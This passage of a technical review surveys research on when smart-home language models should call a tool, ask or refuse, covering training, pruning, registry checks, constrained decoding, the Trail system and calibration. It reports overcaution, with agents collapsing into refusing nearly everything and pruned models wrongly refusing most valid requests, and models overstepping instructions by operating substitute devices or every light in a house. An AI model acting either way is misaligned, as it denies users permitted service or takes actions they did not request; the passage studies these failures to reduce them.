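Ordinary training data for tool use contains many examples of calling a tool and few of declining to call one. *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) provides training and test sets meant to correct this. The sets cover general software tools rather than homes, but the model has the same choice to make. It can call a tool, ask for missing information, say that it can't help, or answer without a tool, which is always wrong in this test.

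A language model created the questions from requests that a tool could fulfil, writing two variants of each where possible. One omits a detail that the tool needs, so the right response is to ask for it. The other asks for something related that the tool can't do. A similar request in a home would be asking a plain light to change colour, which is harder to recognise as unsupported than asking it to order a pizza.

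They trained two models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, in two ways. Ordinary fine-tuning showed the model only the right response. Preference training also showed it a wrong response to the same request and taught it to favour the right one. To keep the models from becoming too cautious, half of the preference data consisted of requests where a tool call was right and the rejected response was a faulty call. The results, in per cent:

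| Model and training | Right kind of response | Correct tool call when one is possible | No call when the tools are irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, ordinary tool data | 47.8 | 57.9 | 41.1 |
| 4B, fine-tuned on When2Call | 67.8 | 51.7 | 67.5 |
| 4B, preference training | 69.1 | 54.0 | 77.4 |
| 8B, ordinary tool data | 49.1 | 62.2 | 36.3 |
| 8B, fine-tuned on When2Call | 68.2 | 57.5 | 61.0 |
| 8B, preference training | 70.0 | 62.5 | 78.1 |

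Fine-tuning made both models better at withholding commands when they should, but lowered their scores by five or six points on requests they should have carried out. With preference training, the models withheld commands even more often, while the 4B model lost four points on valid requests and the 8B model lost none. Training a model on examples of what not to do, including bad calls where a good one was possible, appears to work better than just adding refusals. The last two columns come from a separate public test, so the improvement is not limited to questions written in the style of the training data.

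Rewarding a model for refusing can teach it to refuse almost everything. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) describes agents that search for information and are trained by reinforcement learning, in which they try responses and are rewarded for good ones. When the reward for refusing was 0.05, an agent trained from scratch refused 99.9% of the time. A refusal is rewarded every time, while an attempted answer may get no reward, so an agent that is often wrong early in training can settle on refusing everything. Fine-tuning alone left agents refusing too rarely, at rates of 10% to 13%.

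*AgentAbstain* (2026) offers a way to detect such a collapse, using paired tasks that measure both acting too readily and refusing too readily.

### Making a trained model smaller

If a trained model is still too large for the home, developers can prune it. Zhang and colleagues pruned four Qwen models and then fine-tuned each on about 50,000 requests from HomeBench and two other sources. They removed 10% to 50% of each of the three dense models (Qwen3-4B, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B), which use all their parameters for every token. The fourth, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, is a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many small sub-networks called experts but uses only a few for each token. They removed 10% to 90% of its experts.

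Removing 10% of a dense model lowered accuracy by less than 0.6 points in seven of eight combinations of model and pruning method. Accuracy soon dropped sharply when more was removed. The mixture-of-experts model tolerated pruning much better. Removing 70% of its experts shrank it from 35 billion parameters to about 12.5 billion and lowered accuracy by 0.37 points, a difference that could be due to chance. At one byte per parameter, the smaller version needs about 12.5 GB of memory, which a good home computer can provide.

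Pruning reduced accuracy most on mixed requests and least on unsupported ones. For every additional 10% removed from a dense model, accuracy fell by about 10 points on mixed requests and between 7 and 8 points on supported ones. As pruning increased, models began to get the device and value wrong sooner than the operation. For example, a pruned model might correctly choose to set a brightness but apply it to the wrong light.

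The pruned models kept refusing unsupported requests partly because they refused more requests of every kind. The worst case was the 81% false refusal rate mentioned earlier, for Qwen3-4B with half of the model removed, but another pruning method still led to 56%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a refusal is easier to produce because the model doesn't have to specify a room, device or value. The same difference made declining easier to learn in SimuHome.

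Individual results can also change while the average stays the same. Across pruning levels, the mixture-of-experts model switched between right and wrong on 14% of HomeBench requests, and on 34% of the mixed ones. A command that a household relies on could therefore stop working after an update, even if the developer's overall score is unchanged.

### Reading the registry or remembering the home

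HomeBench's training set has about 490 valid single commands per home, and a typical home has about 140 possible operations, so a model sees each operation three or four times on average. The training set also has about 540 unsupported commands per home. A model could do well on the test by memorizing that a certain home has no dehumidifier in the store room, without checking the registry. Masood and colleagues point out that the test measures how well a model handles familiar homes and phrasing.

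SimuHome is less prone to this problem because Seo and colleagues generated new episodes for training. The model also has to request the device list itself, so it is trained to look things up.

*Hammer* (2024) discourages memorising by replacing the names of functions and their parameters with random strings during training, so that the model has to rely on the descriptions. The benefit may be small. The technique raised average accuracy from 84.9% to 85.6% in *ToolPRM* (2025), which used it to train a model that guides the writing of function calls. But models do rely heavily on names. When *Live API-Bench* (2025) renamed its functions to "func" plus a number, accuracy fell slightly on one group of tasks and severely on two others. In a home, training with random names would only work if the registry also described each method, because a name like `set_brightness` is often the only description.

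A more direct test is to keep some homes out of the training data. Masood and colleagues did this with the model inside Trail, which picks rooms, devices and operations from the current registry. A version trained on 80 homes scored 86.0% on requests from the other 20, and a version trained on all 100 scored 85.9% on the same requests. Remembering those particular homes evidently gave no advantage. But both versions scored just under 70% in newly generated homes with unfamiliar rooms and device types, so holding out 20 homes from the same generator is not a hard enough test. The result also may not apply to models that write whole device calls, which are freer to reproduce what they remember.

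The best evidence on small models that run in the home comes from tests on pairs of nearly identical homes. For example, one home has a balcony heater and the other doesn't, and the user asks the model to turn on the heater in each. The model should call the device in the first home and refuse in the second. A model that ignores each home's list of devices gives the same answer both times, so it can't score more than 50%.

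Masood and colleagues built roughly 200 such pairs. Qwen3.5-4B got 55.1% of the individual requests right with a prompt alone and 79.9% after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model must therefore have got both halves right in at least about 60% of the pairs, while the untrained model can't have done so in more than about 55%, even if all its correct answers came in pairs. So fine-tuning improved the model's use of the registry, and not all of the gain on HomeBench came from memorization. But the fine-tuned model's score fell from 89.7% in familiar homes to 69.8% across all the tests with changed homes or wording, so a high HomeBench score alone is not a good reason to trust it in a new home.

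## Can software checks stop commands that the home does not support?

Code can reliably stop a command for a room, device, method or value that is missing from the home registry, because it can look up each part of the command and reject the command if any lookup fails. But the registry doesn't show what the user wanted, so the same code lets through a valid call to the wrong device.

Developers can put the check in three places:

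- After generation: the model writes a device call, and code looks it up before sending it.
- During generation: code blocks any token that could not belong to a valid call.
- Instead of generation: the model writes no call and only picks from lists that code takes from the registry.

### Checking the finished command

Suppose the model writes `balcony.light.set_brightness(150)`. The checking code finds the balcony in the registry, then the light on the balcony, then `set_brightness` among the light's methods. All three lookups succeed, but 150 is outside the range of 0 to 100, so the code blocks the call.

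DS-IA, the system that Jin and colleagues published in March 2026, makes the first three lookups but not the fourth, so it would let this call through. A language model also judges the request beforehand. In their worked example, the home has a reading lamp in the bedroom, an unlocked front door, and a kitchen without a dehumidifier. The user asks to turn on the lamp, set the kitchen dehumidifier to 50% and lock the door.

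1. The language model reads the request and the home state. For each command, it judges whether the room exists, whether the device is in it and whether the device supports the action, and it gives a reason.
2. If the model found nothing that the home could do, DS-IA would refuse here. In this case it labels the request as mixed and continues.
3. The model receives a second prompt, which includes its earlier reasons, and writes the device calls. In the example it still writes one for the dehumidifier.
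4. Code looks up all three calls. The lamp and the lock pass. The dehumidifier fails, so the code replaces its call with an error marker.
5. The lamp comes on, the door locks, and the user learns that the dehumidifier was not found.

Jin and colleagues tested DS-IA on HomeBench with Qwen2.5-7B. These are the exact-match scores, in per cent, next to those of the same model with a plain prompt and four examples, and of SAGE:

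| Requests | Plain prompt | SAGE | DS-IA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid single | 67.0 | 48.6 | 50.4 |
| Unsupported single | 14.1 | 29.8 | 87.0 |
| Valid multiple | 37.6 | 9.1 | 50.0 |
| Unsupported multiple | 0.0 | 0.0 | 38.5 |
| Mixed | 0.5 | 1.8 | 24.5 |
| All | 30.0 | about 29.5 | 58.6 |

The paper reports 1.8% as SAGE's overall score and explains why it is so low. But 1.8% is SAGE's score on mixed requests only, and its average score across the five classes is about 29.5%.

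DS-IA's overall score is almost twice that of the plain prompt, but it carries out only half of the valid single commands, compared with two thirds for the plain prompt. If failing to carry out a valid command counts the same as failing to reject an unsupported one, DS-IA does better on single commands only in homes where more than about 18% of them are unsupported. More than half of the single commands in HomeBench are unsupported, so the benchmark heavily favours DS-IA.

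### Which part of DS-IA did the work

A test by Jin and colleagues suggests that the code produced the jump from 14% to 87%, although they credit the first stage, in which the model judges the request. On a sample of 1,000 tasks, the complete system refused 88.7% of unsupported single commands, and it still refused 83.3% with the first stage removed.

Jin and colleagues almost certainly left the lookups on in this test, though they never say so. They removed only the first stage, and the lookups belong to the second. The second-stage prompt is also nearly identical to the HomeBench prompt, with which the same model refused 14.1%, so only the lookups could plausibly account for the other 69 points. The first stage added about five more.

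The number of calls to the model supports this reading. The first stage rejected 181 of the 1,000 tasks. If the sample had the same mix of tasks as the full test set, it contained about 390 unsupported single commands, and DS-IA refused about 345 of them. Even if the first stage never rejected a valid command, it can account for only slightly more than half of these refusals.

It probably rejected some. If the registry is accurate, a correct call passes every lookup, so the code can't have caused the drop on valid commands. The drop more likely came from the first stage or the reasons it adds to the second prompt. The ablation measured only refusals, so it can't confirm this.

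However, the lookups change less in a home than the 69 points suggest. Most of the calls they caught were for devices or methods that don't exist, which a real platform would have rejected anyway. The user gets a clear refusal instead of a technical error, but no device behaves differently. The dangerous cases are the 17% of unsupported commands that got past the lookups when the first stage was off, because most of them were presumably valid calls that the user hadn't asked for. With the first stage on, that share fell to 11%, so the first stage may prevent a third of the unwanted actions even though it adds little to the score.

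The first stage uses about 3,300 tokens per task, which nearly doubles the total, even though it saves 181 calls to the second stage. Jin and colleagues argue that it adds cheap input tokens to save expensive generated ones. But the second stage uses about 3,100 tokens per call to write what is usually one short command, so most of the tokens saved by skipping a call are also input tokens.

### Giving the model a second try

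When a lookup fails, the software can refuse the command or send the error back to the model. *LocalIntent* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tried the second option with four models of 2 to 9 billion parameters that control a building. If the software rejected a model's output, it called the model once more with the error in the prompt. It accepted the new version only if that version passed the check and changed no more than the error required.

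This repair corrected the action or its values in 27 of about 620 outputs. It never improved the choice of device, because the rule against large changes mostly prevented that. For the largest model running on a laptop, the average time for a request that did not set up an automation rose from 22 to 30 seconds. This kind of repair is useful for missing or badly formatted values.

When a device is missing, asking the model to try again can make errors more likely, because it pushes the model to find a command that passes the checks. When Masood and colleagues rebuilt *AdaHome*, its retry prompt listed the errors and told the model to answer again using only the names in the home. Neither that prompt nor the planning prompts mentioned refusing. The rebuilt system correctly refused in only 2% of cases where the necessary capability information was missing. Its other prompts may also have contributed,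 but a retry prompt should always say that refusing is allowed.

### Restricting what the model can write

The second kind of check, constrained decoding, works inside the generation loop. Before the model emits each token, code goes through the vocabulary and tests whether the text so far plus that token could still become a valid call. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the rest:

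P′(t) = P(t) ÷ (sum of P over all allowed tokens)

*Measuring and Mitigating Constraint Violations of In-Context Learning for Utterance-to-API Semantic Parsing* (2023) describes an early version of this kind of check for software functions. Once the model has written a function's name, it can continue only with arguments that belong to that function. In the home with four devices, a model that has written `living_room.light.` could continue only with `turn_on`, `turn_off` or `set_brightness`.

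Software rules can prevent a model from making calls that a service does not support. Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations*, derived such rules automatically from the documentation of web services. Invalid addresses, methods and arguments fell to zero, and the share of correct calls more than doubled on average on their synthetic tasks. However, all of these tasks had a solution, so they included no requests that the model should have refused.

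When a refusal is right, the rescaling can do harm. Suppose a user asks for the bedroom air conditioner, which doesn't exist, and the model's first word has these probabilities (the numbers are invented):

| First word | No restriction | Registry names or refusal | Registry names only |
|---|---|---|---|
| `bedroom` | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| `living_room` | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| `error_input` | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0 |
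| `balcony` | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

Without a restriction, the model writes a call for the bedroom, the platform rejects it, and nothing happens. If the code allows only names from the registry, the model has to pick a real room and sets the living-room thermostat, so the check itself causes forced grounding. Allowing `error_input` makes a refusal possible, but in this example the model still picks the living room.

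Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, measured how often that happens. Small Qwen3 models had to choose among ten software tools or answer "None". In half of the 400 test items, none of the tools fitted. Here are the English results, in per cent:

| Model | Correct "None", free | Correct "None", restricted | Right tool, free | Right tool, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 65.0 | 35.5 | 26.0 | 43.0 |
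| Qwen3-1.7B | 77.0 | 50.5 | 33.8 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 57.0 | 48.2 | 12.9 | 72.5 |

Under the restriction, all three models picked the right tool more often but correctly declined unsupported requests less often, even though they could always answer "None". Lee separately tested stopping the answer after one line, and this accounted for most of the largest model's gain in picking tools. In Korean, only the 1.7B model clearly declined less often.

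In an exploratory analysis by Lee, the loss from the restriction was unrelated to how much probability the code removed when that was below about half, but rose steeply above that. In the invented example, the code removes 90%. Software could treat such a large removal as a sign that the model would otherwise have written something the home doesn't have, and refuse the request instead of rescaling the remaining probabilities.

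Constrained decoding can also make the values in a valid call wrong. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, had Qwen2.5-1.5B turn 200 requests into calendar entries. All entries had a valid format with or without constrained decoding, but 91.5% were correct without it and 48.0% with it. For one 30-minute meeting, the constrained model wrote a duration of 180 minutes. Of its 104 wrong entries, 102 had only the duration wrong, which looks more like a quirk of this model and format than a general loss of ability. Another small model in Ray's tests became more accurate when constrained. Still, a developer who checks only whether outputs are valid would miss such errors, including a command that runs a heater for 180 minutes instead of 30. Ray recommends letting the model work out its answer freely and then putting it into the required format.

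### Trail: choosing from the registry

Trail, which Masood and colleagues released in November 2026, avoids writing altogether. It uses a decision model, a language model that gives each option on a list a probability instead of composing text. Theirs is JevK5, an open model built on Qwen3.5-4B. For "dim the living room light to 40%" in the home with four devices, Trail works like this:

1. If the request contains several commands, code splits it and handles each one separately.
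2. The model chooses a room from living room, balcony, front door and "none".
3. It chooses a device from the living room's light and thermostat, and "none".
4. It chooses an operation from turn_on, turn_off, set_brightness and "none".
5. Code multiplies the probabilities of the three choices. If they are 0.97, 0.96 and 0.95, the result is 0.88.
6. If the result is below 0.27, Trail refuses. Otherwise it works out the value, which here is 40.

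Written as a formula, the confidence in room r, device d and operation o for a command s is

c(s) = p(r | s) × p(d | s, r) × p(o | s, r, d).

How Trail sets the value depends on the request. It reads a stated number directly from the request. For "2 degrees cooler", code subtracts 2 from the current temperature. For "a bit warmer", the model first picks from a few evenly spaced temperatures and then from the numbers around its choice. For a setting such as an operating mode, the model picks from the device's list. Trail rejects any value outside the allowed range.

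Trail always follows the most likely real option, even when the "none" option scores higher, but it keeps the real option's original probability. For the bedroom air conditioner, "none" might get 0.85 and the living room 0.10. The product of the steps' probabilities can then be no higher than 0.10, so Trail refuses. Masood and colleagues chose this design so that a single uncertain step doesn't decide the outcome.

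Trail can also act when "none" was the most likely answer. If the model gives "none" 0.55 and the living room 0.45, and the next two choices get 0.9 each, the product of 0.45, 0.9 and 0.9 is about 0.36 and Trail goes ahead. Trail can act on ambiguous requests too. An even split between two lights gives each about 0.5, so Trail refuses "turn off the light" only if the model also gives "none" a large share, as it did in the paper's demonstration.

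These checks depend on how accurate the model's probabilities are. Sharma, Duncan and colleagues (2026) warn in *TypedBench* that software may take unintended actions if a decision model's probabilities are wrong or change with the wording, and that the model leaves no written reasoning to inspect. Masood and colleagues checked their model's probabilities on held-out decisions and used validation requests to choose the threshold of 0.27. They trained the model on 100,000 single decisions, and as many as half of the examples for rooms, devices and operations were refusals.

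### Trail in familiar and changed homes

Masood and colleagues built two main test sets. Trek-Base is the reworded version of HomeBench described earlier and uses familiar homes. Trek-Robust has about 2,000 requests in nine categories, each of which changes the home, its description or the wording. GPT-5 generated six categories and a program built the other three. The researchers compared Trail with other local systems, most of which they rebuilt. One of these, VCU-LLM, is a fine-tuned 1-billion-parameter model that looks up similar requests.

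| System | Trek-Base (%) | Trek-Robust (%) | Median time on Trek-Base (s) | 90th percentile (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trail | 86.2 | 85.3 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, fine-tuned | 89.7 | 69.8 | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| VCU-LLM | 84.9 | 50.5 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Domux | 51.7 | 46.7 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| Sasha | 46.3 | 46.3 | 1.80 | 4.54 |
| AdaHome | 30.6 | 32.9 | 1.30 | 2.64 |

Trail is fast because each decision needs only a short list and a one-letter answer. It takes a third as long as the fine-tuned model on a typical request. It is barely faster on the slowest tenth of requests, probably because each extra command needs at least three more decisions.

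In familiar homes, the fine-tuned model beat Trail on every style of wording, by 0.4 points on the original requests and by about 7 points on requests that state only a goal. Trail's advantage comes entirely from Trek-Robust:

| What changed | Trail (%) | Qwen3.5-4B, fine-tuned (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability information hidden or marked unknown | 88.5 | 24.5 |
| Relative changes that depend on the home state | 99.5 | 47.0 |
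| Commands in another platform's format | 91.5 | 60.0 |
| Pairs of nearly identical homes | 85.1 | 79.9 |
| Operations missing or new | 67.0 | 62.0 |
| Completely new homes | 68.5 | 67.0 |
| New names for rooms or devices | 92.0 | 91.5 |
| Registry enlarged to as many as 1,000 operations | 90.5 | 95.0 |
| Registry written in another layout | 85.5 | 91.0 |

The first three rows account for nearly all of the difference. On the other six categories together, Trail scored 82% and the fine-tuned model 81%.

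In those three rows, ordinary code subtracts the 2 degrees and fills in the command in whatever format the registry uses. When the registry hides a light's set_brightness method, Trail's list leaves it out, so the model can't choose it. A fine-tuned model can still write the hidden method, but a simple lookup would catch it. Domux, whose labels Masood and colleagues matched to the registry with code, correctly refused 69.0% of the requests with missing information, despite its poor overall score.

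Masood and colleagues did not test the fine-tuned model with a check on its output. This is the most important missing comparison, because such a check might have closed much of the gap. Their results show that using the registry is better than relying on a model's memory, but they do not show that choosing from lists is better than writing a call and then checking it.

Trail does worst in the categories that matter most to someone installing it. In completely new homes it failed on almost a third of requests, about as many as the fine-tuned model. These homes are difficult partly because their device types are unfamiliar and partly because most rooms contain two or three devices of the same type, such as a ceiling light and a desk lamp. The paper gives one score per category, so it is unclear how often Trail wrongly refused a request and how often it operated the wrong device.

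The scores on longer requests may also be too high. GPT-5 reworded the HomeBench requests under instructions to start every command after the first with "Also", which makes the requests easy to split. People are more likely to say "dim the light and close the blinds".

### Names that are not in the registry

A system that accepts only what is in the registry will refuse "the front light" if the registry lists that device as `hallway.light`. Trail therefore stores nicknames, recently used devices and preferred settings separately for each user. When somebody says "call the hallway light the front light", the model picks out the nickname and code links it to the registry entry. A later request for the front light maps directly to that device, and the model only has to choose the operation.

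To test this, Masood and colleagues built Trek-Memory, a set of 100 long conversations with about 2,900 added turns that set, use or correct such information. Trail got 27.7% of those turns right without the memory and 75.6% with it, and its accuracy on the other turns barely changed. The fine-tuned model reached 42.5% with the entire conversation in its prompt. The memory added about 0.04 seconds to a typical request. Code can still check the resulting call because the nicknames point to registry entries.

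### Possible calls that nobody wanted

A registry check passes a valid call to the wrong device, like the Qwen models' thermostat calls in the four-device home. How often this happens depends on the home and the model. In *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model*, Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on the device lists of a real household and a real office, both of which run Home Assistant, an open-source home platform. In 39 of the requests, the user asked for something that the site did not have, often a device that existed at the other site. The models answered these with 70 commands, although the prompt told them never to substitute another device. Of these commands, 53 named a device that existed at the site.

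Checking names against the registry would therefore have stopped only 17 of the 70 commands. Constrained decoding without a way to refuse would have turned those 17 into commands for real devices as well. At least 60 of the 70 came from two small models, Gemma4 E2B and Qwen3.5 2B, so the figures are weak evidence about larger ones. Claude Sonnet 5 got 99.1% of all device-control requests right in this test, and Gemma4 12B, which ran locally, got 95.7% right.

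This is almost the reverse of the result on HomeBench, where DS-IA's lookups caught most of the wrong calls. Device naming may explain the difference. In HomeBench, a model can build `store_room.dehumidifiers` from the user's own words, and the lookup fails. Home Assistant uses identifiers such as `media_player.living_room_tv`, which a model has to copy from the list, so a wrong choice tends to be a real device, which the lookup accepts. If so, registry checks would be less useful on a platform like Home Assistant than DS-IA's results suggest.

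Larger models can make the same kind of mistake. When Kasnesis and colleagues ran the live system on Claude Sonnet 5, a user asked it to turn on the living-room lights whenever the living-room door opened. The room had no door sensor, and the system switched on every light in the house. Versions that used local models for this step replied that the sensor was missing.

Liu and colleagues used a check that also covered values, but many of the outputs that passed it were still wrong. Of 620 outputs, 511 passed, and 277 of those differed from the answer key in at least one respect. Some of the differences were probably harmless, because the scoring was strict and a few requests had more than one good answer. Even so, passing the check was weak evidence that an output was right.

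To catch such errors, software has to compare the call with the request. *SmartIntent* (2026) describes a system for buildings in which code decides whether a command is possible, and a language model only judges whether it matches what the user asked for. That judgement can be wrong too, but it can't make an impossible command pass.

A simple rule could help with explicit requests. If the user names a room, the call must be for that room. This would have stopped SAGE from switching off the dehumidifier in the study when the user had asked for the one in the store room. The rule doesn't help with "it's too sticky in here", which names neither a room nor a device.

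### When the registry is out of date

Every check described here relies on the software's copy of the registry, and Jin and colleagues list this dependence as DS-IA's main limitation. If someone has unplugged a heater since the last update, the call passes the lookup and then fails at the platform. If someone has just installed a lamp, the assistant refuses to switch it on. Constrained decoding can't generate the new lamp's name, and Trail's lists don't include it.

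An outdated home state is harder to notice because it produces valid calls with wrong values. Suppose Trail's stored state has the thermostat at 21 °C, but a resident has turned it up to 24 °C by hand. If the user asks for 2 degrees cooler, Trail sets it to 19 °C instead of 22 °C. Trail's score of 99.5% on relative changes applies only when the stored state is correct.

Masood and colleagues' instructions for generating Trek-Robust allowed the main list of methods in some homes to contain old entries while the device's own list was current. These cases count towards the score for missing information, so Trail's 88.5% on that score doesn't show how it handles outdated entries.

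Reading the registry again before every command would prevent most of these errors but would slow down every request. A faster option is to read it again only when a lookup fails and then repeat the check. This would find the new lamp but would add a short delay before a refusal. It would not detect the unplugged heater, which passes the lookup, so the assistant still has to handle errors from the platform. For relative changes, the software can read the one value it needs just before the calculation.

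## When should the system act, ask or refuse?

A registry check can show that the four-device home has two lights, but not which one a user means by "turn off the light". The assistant can act on its best guess, ask a question or refuse. The right choice depends on how likely the guess is to be correct and how serious each kind of mistake would be for the user.

### The cost of each choice

Let p be the probability that the best candidate call is the one the user wanted. Acting is a mistake with probability 1 − p, and refusing is a mistake with probability p. Answering a question takes the user the same small effort whether or not the call is right.

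Only the ratios between the penalties matter, so the scale is arbitrary. For a light, we might set the penalty at 1 for a wrong action or a false refusal and 0.3 for a question. For unlocking the front door, we might raise the penalty for a wrong action to 99 and keep the others the same.

| Choice | Expected cost | Light | Unlocking the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | (1 − p) × cost of a wrong action | 1 − p | 99 × (1 − p) |
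| Ask | Cost of a question | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Refuse | p × cost of a false refusal | p | p |

The assistant should pick the option with the lowest expected loss. For the light, that means refusing when p is below 0.3, asking when it is between 0.3 and 0.7, and acting when it is above 0.7. For the door, acting has a lower expected loss than asking only if 99 × (1 − p) is less than 0.3, so p has to be above about 0.997. If the assistant is 95% sure, it should switch the light without asking but ask before unlocking the door.

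How serious a mistake is depends on the action as well as the device. Locking a door by mistake is usually less serious than unlocking it, and turning an oven off by mistake is usually less serious than turning it on.

If the assistant can't ask, it should act when

p > cost of a wrong action ÷ (cost of a wrong action + cost of a false refusal).

This gives a threshold of 0.5 for the light and 0.99 for the door. *MICE for CATs* (Subramani, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) applies the same rule to general software tools, with thresholds of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 for low, medium and high risk.

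Trail uses the same threshold, 0.27, for every device. If its probabilities are accurate, this threshold implies that a wrong action is about a third as bad as a false refusal (0.27 ÷ 0.73 ≈ 0.37). That may be reasonable for a light. For the door, acting at p = 0.3 would have an expected loss of 69, compared with 0.3 for refusing. Trail also checks the user's permissions, but this doesn't help when it misinterprets a request from a resident who is allowed to unlock the door.

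If Masood and colleagues chose the threshold to get the most validation requests right, a value below 0.5 makes sense. Suppose the living-room light has a probability of 0.40, the balcony light 0.35 and "none" 0.25. Acting on the living-room light would be right 40% of the time, and refusing only 25%. But under exact match, switching the wrong light and unlocking the wrong door both score zero.

The simple rule ignores the harm of refusing when the best guess is wrong but the home has the device the user wanted. If a room has five lamps and each has a 0.2 probability of being the one the user meant, the assistant would refuse under this rule, even though the user certainly wanted one of them. A better estimate of the expected harm of refusing is the probability that the home can fulfil the request at all, multiplied by the harm of a false refusal. With this estimate, the assistant would ask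 which lamp the user means.

A single confidence score can't show whether the system should act, ask or refuse, because it doesn't identify why confidence is low. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) points out that ambiguity in a request calls for a question, while missing knowledge calls for looking something up or handing over the decision. In a home, confidence may also be low because the device doesn't exist, in which case the system should refuse.

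### Can the probabilities be trusted?

The cost rule works only if the probabilities are *calibrated*, meaning they match how often the system is right. Of the calls it gives an 80% probability, about 80% should be what the user wanted.

To be useful for deciding which calls to carry out, an assistant's probabilities must be higher for correct calls than for wrong ones, as well as calibrated. An assistant that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% for every call is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help anyone tell which calls are correct.

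Subramani and colleagues tested what happens when software uses a model's own probabilities to decide whether to act. Three small Llama models wrote calls to 50 software tools. In the high-risk setting, a correct call earned 1 point, a wrong call lost 9, and doing nothing earned 0. Acting only when the model's probability was above 0.9 gave average scores of −0.32, −0.58 and −1.53, all worse than never acting, because the models were overconfident.

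The researchers then trained a small classifier to give better probabilities. It compares the final call with what the model's earlier layers would have produced, on the theory that an answer that changes abruptly in the last layers is less trustworthy. With the best version of this classifier, the high-risk scores rose to between 0.01 and 0.02, barely better than doing nothing. In the low-risk setting, the original probabilities did almost as well as the new ones. Calibration therefore matters much more for high-risk devices, such as the front door, than for low-risk ones, such as a lamp.

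Asking the model how sure it is may not help either. Lin and colleagues tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps, and the models' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than the step number alone.

When a system makes several choices, multiplying their calibrated probabilities may not give a calibrated probability for the whole command. Suppose an assistant makes three choices, each right 90% of the time. Multiplying gives a 73% chance that the whole command is right. But if the same misheard nickname causes all the errors, they occur together and the command is right 90% of the time. Lin and colleagues prove the general point with two steps that each depend on the same coin toss. The product is 1/4, but the true chance that both succeed is 1/2 if they need the same side of the coin and 0 if they need opposite sides.

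Trail compares a product of probabilities with its threshold. Masood and colleagues tested Trail's calibration on about 7,000 individual decisions and found that the probabilities needed no adjustment. They don't report whether the product is calibrated, so a product of 0.27 may not mean a 27% chance that Trail is right.

### Why most refusals can be wrong

Even a low rate of false refusals can produce more wrong refusals than right ones if unsupported requests are rare. Suppose that a household makes 1,000 requests and 2% of them are unsupported. The assistant refuses 88% of unsupported requests, like the best model on HomeBench in 2025, and wrongly refuses 3% of supported ones:

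- right refusals: 20 × 0.88 ≈ 18
- wrong refusals: 980 × 0.03 ≈ 29

More than 60% of the assistant's refusals are wrong. Even if it refused all 20 unsupported requests, its wrong refusals would outnumber the right ones. On HomeBench, where 52% of single commands are unsupported, the same assistant would make about 459 right refusals and only 14 wrong ones per 1,000 commands, so the problem doesn't show in the benchmark results.

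Refusing can still be worthwhile if wrong actions do enough harm. This assistant attempts 18 fewer unsupported requests than one that never refuses, but it makes 29 more false refusals. It is the better choice only if each avoided attempt would have done more than about 1.7 times as much harm as a false refusal. Many of those attempts would have done little harm, because the platform would have rejected the call.

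### What people say to Midea's assistant

The best available figures on how often people make such requests come from the appliance maker Midea. Men, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Reject or Not?*, collected 11,913 utterances from its users' logs and labelled each one "accept" or "reject". Rejection here happens before the assistant interprets a command, so a rejected utterance goes no further. Of the 12 classes, these are the most relevant:

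| Class | Label | Utterances |
|---|---|---|
| Command that Midea supports | Accept | 9,872 |
| Chat that the assistant can answer | Accept | 1,093 |
| Clear command that Midea does not support yet | Accept | 26 |
| Obviously unreasonable command, such as setting the air conditioner to 40 °C | Reject | 232 |
| Garbled transcripts and meaningless fragments | Reject | 154 |
| Sounds that do not come from a person | Reject | 53 |
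| People talking to each other or themselves | Reject | 30 |

The unreasonable commands and the clear but unsupported ones make up 2.2% of the total, close to the 2% assumed above. The true share of unsupported requests could be higher, because "supported" means only that Midea's assistant offers the function. Some of the 9,872 commands may have been for appliances that the home didn't have.

It makes sense to label the 26 unsupported commands as ones to accept, because the assistant can then explain what it can't do. If the software ignored them, the user would get no reply.

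For their own method, Men and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on equal numbers of utterances to accept and to reject, then added the household's recent conversations to its prompt. To avoid repeating mistakes, the system also searches a collection of that family's commands that it had wrongly rejected and retrieves the three most similar to the new request.

The method got 96.75% of decisions right, which sounds better than it is. Because 95% of the utterances are acceptable, a program that accepted everything would score 95.0%. Multiplying the reported accuracy in each class by the size of the class gives a clearer picture:

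| System | Overall accuracy | Right rejections (of 595) | Wrong rejections (of 11,318) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 95.0% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5-Chat with the researchers' prompt | 90% | about 280 | about 860 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B | 96.4% | about 260 | about 90 |
| Full method | 96.75% | about 300 | about 90 |

GPT-5-Chat accepted more than 92% of valid utterances, but it still made about three wrong rejections for every correct one. This is the base-rate problem: valid utterances far outnumber those that should be rejected, so even a low error rate on them produces many wrong rejections. Fine-tuning almost eliminated these errors. Using the household's history and past mistakes added roughly 40 correct rejections without adding wrong ones.

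Even the full method rejected only 42% of the unreasonable commands. Ordinary code could catch some of the rest by checking ranges, since no normal air conditioner can be set to 40 °C.

The wording of the prompt can also shift a model from rejecting too many requests to accepting too many. Men and colleagues converted the utterances into synthetic speech and gave them to Qwen3-Omni, which takes audio directly. Neither a general prompt nor one containing the researchers' detailed rules made the model good at telling valid utterances from those it should reject. With the general prompt, it rejected about 87% of the utterances it should have but accepted only 42% of the valid ones. With the detailed rules, it rejected only 24% of the utterances it should have but accepted 90% of the valid ones.

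### When a question is worth asking

An assistant can sometimes check the state of the home instead of asking the user a question. Jin and colleagues give the example of a user who says "turn on the lamp" in a bedroom with two lamps. If one is on and the other is off, the assistant should switch on the one that is off. If both are off, it should ask which one.

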